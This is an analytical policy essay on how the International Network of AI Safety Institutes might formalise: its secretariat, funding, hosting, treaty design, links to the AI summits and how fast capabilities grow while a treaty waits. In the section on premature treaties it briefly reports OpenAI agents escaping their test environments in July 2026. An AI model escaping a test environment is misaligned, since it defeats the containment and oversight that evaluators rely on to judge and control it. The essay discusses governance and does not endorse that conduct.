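*Safer together* (The Future Society, 2024), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares three kinds of secretariat. A secretariat that rotates between countries spreads influence but loses knowledge at each handover. A fixed secretariat in one country keeps its staff and contacts, but the other members may suspect the host of favouring itself. A secretariat hosted by the OECD or the UN could have more legitimacy and legal protection, but might work slowly and pay less attention to frontier AI.

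Adan and colleagues wanted a small secretariat with permanent places for the United Kingdom and the United States, and one to three places that rotated among the other core members. The people in it would represent their countries, so it would be closer to a steering committee than to a staff working for the network. Adan and colleagues kept it modest because they did not want it to become an independent centre of power early on.

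The idea of a joint British and American core looks out of date now that the United Kingdom coordinates the network. This arrangement is most like a fixed secretariat in one country, except that its staff answer only to the British government. The UK government announced no term for the role and no rule for passing it on.

The members have also begun to divide up the work. According to UK AISI, by July 2026 Singapore's institute had written about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when time and computing power are short. Ten institutes can write guidance this way, but a shared library of tests would be harder to run without central staff, because someone has to keep it secure and replace tests that have become too easy. *Safer together* also warns that members who rely on each other's specialities could lose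 access to them in a political dispute.

Central staff need money that does not depend on one government. In November 2024 governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, but each funder controlled its own share. South Korea, for example, promised $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute's programme. The American share of $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025.

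A shared budget could be small. At Brookings' lower estimate for a new AI body, $5 million a year, each of the ten members would pay $500,000 if they split it equally, or about 5 per cent of a typical institute's budget in 2024. Equal shares would be hardest on the smallest institutes, so Adan and colleagues suggest voluntary contributions at first and later a formula based on factors such as national income. CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, and its founding convention requires them to review the shares every three years, as Huang notes on Völkerrechtsblog.

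Adan and colleagues would also consider letting companies fund particular projects, under strong transparency rules. Such funding would be hard to defend if the same secretariat helped to judge those companies' models.

### A host, an association or a treaty

The members could form a Swiss association, as the Financial Stability Board did, or ask an existing organisation to host them. They could agree on an association themselves, but a host would need the consent of its own member states. Three of the ten members would have no vote on an OECD decision to host them, because Kenya and Singapore do not belong to the OECD and the European Union takes part in its work without being a member state.

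If the network became a legal person, the most valuable contract it could sign would give it access to models before their release. Adan and colleagues advised against seeking this access in 2024. They thought companies shared models with the British and American institutes partly because those governments could pressure them, which the network could not. Sharing with all ten institutes would also create more places where secrets might leak. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreign users off from Claude Mythos 5 strengthens their case.

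Legal personality might therefore be more useful at first for mutual recognition, under which each member would accept the others' test results. According to *Safer together*, this should save developers from repeating the same tests in several countries. Someone would have to check that every institute met a common standard, and the members would have to agree who was liable if a faulty test let a dangerous model through. The partners in the International Space Station handled a similar problem by agreeing not to bring claims against each other. A similar waiver would protect the institutes but would not help people harmed by the model.

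The last step is a treaty, which only governments can make. France and the European Union are both members of the network, and the EU's AI Act already regulates general-purpose models, so France and the EU would first have to settle which commitments each could make. If the United States refused to sign, the other members could go ahead without it and still meet the American institute in the network.

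### The link to the summits

The leaders and ministers who attend the AI summits can commit their governments, which the heads of the institutes cannot do. CSIS therefore wanted the network to keep using the summits as its main public venue. The network has instead moved closer to research conferences, meeting alongside NeurIPS in San Diego and the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, although its members also planned to meet at the Indian summit. Research conferences suit the testing work but give ministers less reason to take an interest in it.

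*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed regular contact between the summits and the network. It also proposed a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next, and separate tracks for governing advanced AI and for its public benefits. Its last proposal was to choose hosts two years ahead and have them work with their predecessors and successors. Governments have come closest to adopting that one, since Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have already agreed to host the next two summits, but the summits still have no core team.

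The memo points out that governments usually create an organisation first, and its secretariat then convenes the summits. With AI, the summits came first, so governments would have to create the organisation afterwards. This order takes fewer resources at the start but may make later negotiations more complicated.

Merging the summits with the network would be difficult because they involve different countries. Velasco and colleagues list 16 possible members for their track on advanced AI: nine of the network's ten members (all but Kenya), plus China, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. They warn that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network.

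It would be simpler for ministers from the network's member countries to approve a stronger mandate at the Geneva summit in June 2027 and agree to pay for a few staff. They could do both without a treaty and without asking the other countries at the summit to join.

### The danger of a treaty that comes too early

A treaty could also make cooperation worse. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that locking in a badly designed central body might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective organisation can survive for decades and get in the way of better ones. If it failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in international AI governance.

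Cihon and colleagues argue that central bodies can be brittle because they are hard to reform and because companies can lobby a single organisation more cheaply than many. In the 1990s, for instance, the International Labour Organization had great difficulty changing how it made rules and who took part. Cihon and colleagues accept that having many organisations can also favour companies, because a powerful company can afford to send people to every forum and a small charity cannot.

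Recent events partly support the worry about bad design. A treaty written in 2024 might well have focused on testing chatbots before release. Such a treaty would not have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environments in July 2026, because the danger arose during testing.

But separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch from the chemicals that damaged it to hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty worsened climate change, which other treaties were trying to limit, and governments took decades to fix this. AI bodies could clash similarly if one told evaluators to publish their methods so that others could repeat the tests, and another told them to keep the methods secret to prevent misuse.

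Cihon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how a central body is designed, and that a well-designed one could be worth having. They argue from selected historical cases and wrote before the network existed, so their paper is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for judging whether 2026 is too early for a formal body.

### Clauses that leave room to change

The 2024 mission statement helps in one respect, because it calls the network's four priorities "a first step" and sets no end date. Members can therefore add tasks without negotiating a new founding document. Lenz and colleagues found that regional organisations with open-ended contracts grew faster, although those organisations already had treaties.

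The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no review date. A clause requiring members to reconsider its staff, budget and legal form every three years would put formalisation on the agenda even if no government wanted to raise it. Cihon and colleagues also mention sunset clauses, which end an arrangement unless its members renew it. In a body that works by consensus, one unhappy member could then close the network by refusing to renew it. It would be safer to let the network continue unless members agreed to end it, and to use sunset clauses for individual tests, which can give false reassurance when out of date.

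An accession rule should specify what a candidate has to show, who decides and by when. If every member had to agree, the United States could keep China out indefinitely, and a treaty based on the same membership would start without China. A two-thirds vote would remove this veto, but a member that lost an important vote might leave.

If the members did negotiate a treaty, they could start with a framework convention that sets up a council, a secretariat and a budget, and creates a general duty to cooperate on testing. Separate protocols could later add the most difficult duties, which concern incident reports, access to models and inspections. A country could then join the convention and report incidents without accepting inspectors. Huang favours this design because obligations can grow as governments agree on them.

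If every party to the convention had to approve each protocol, a government could join and then block inspections for everyone. The convention should therefore let the countries that want a protocol adopt it among themselves. Even then, a protocol could take years. The Kyoto Protocol, which added emission targets to the UN climate convention, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

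### How far AI could advance while a treaty waits

As an illustration, suppose governments sign an AI treaty that takes 13 months to enter into force, as ASEAN's charter did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

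In the thirteen months between signature and entry into force, the length of tasks AI models can manage would double about 3.6 times, a roughly twelvefold increase. The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A twelvefold increase would bring that to about 330 hours, or eight working weeks.

Suppose the treaty also required inspections for any model with a horizon above 54 hours, twice the longest horizon at signature. Models would pass that limit after 3.6 months, more than nine months before the treaty took effect. A rule that negotiators meant for a few exceptional models would therefore apply to every leading developer from the first day.

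The trend may not last. If it continued for the eight years that the Kyoto Protocol took to enter into force, it would lengthen the horizon about 100 millionfold, which is a good reason not to extrapolate very far. A model with a horizon twelve times as long is also not necessarily twelve times as dangerous.

The example counts against putting technical thresholds in a treaty's text, but not against having a treaty. Voting rules, budgets, inspectors' immunities and a developer's duty to give access do not depend on the length of the tasks a model can complete. The treaty could let a technical committee set the thresholds, and each new threshold could take effect after 60 days unless a third of the members objected. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow by about half in that time.

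Governments might not like this solution, because they would be ratifying a treaty without knowing what thresholds the committee would later set. Legislators in particular might refuse to approve it. Negotiators could let each country opt out of any new threshold, but a country that opted out of all of them would hardly be bound by the treaty.

Rapid progress is also a reason to start early. ASEAN's leaders took about two years to write their charter and another 13 months to bring it into force. If governments waited for an alarming AI model and then took three years to set up a formal body, horizons would grow about a thousandfold over those three years on the current trend. Governments could shorten the wait by drafting a treaty in advance and applying it provisionally from signature, as the oil-importing countries did in 1974.
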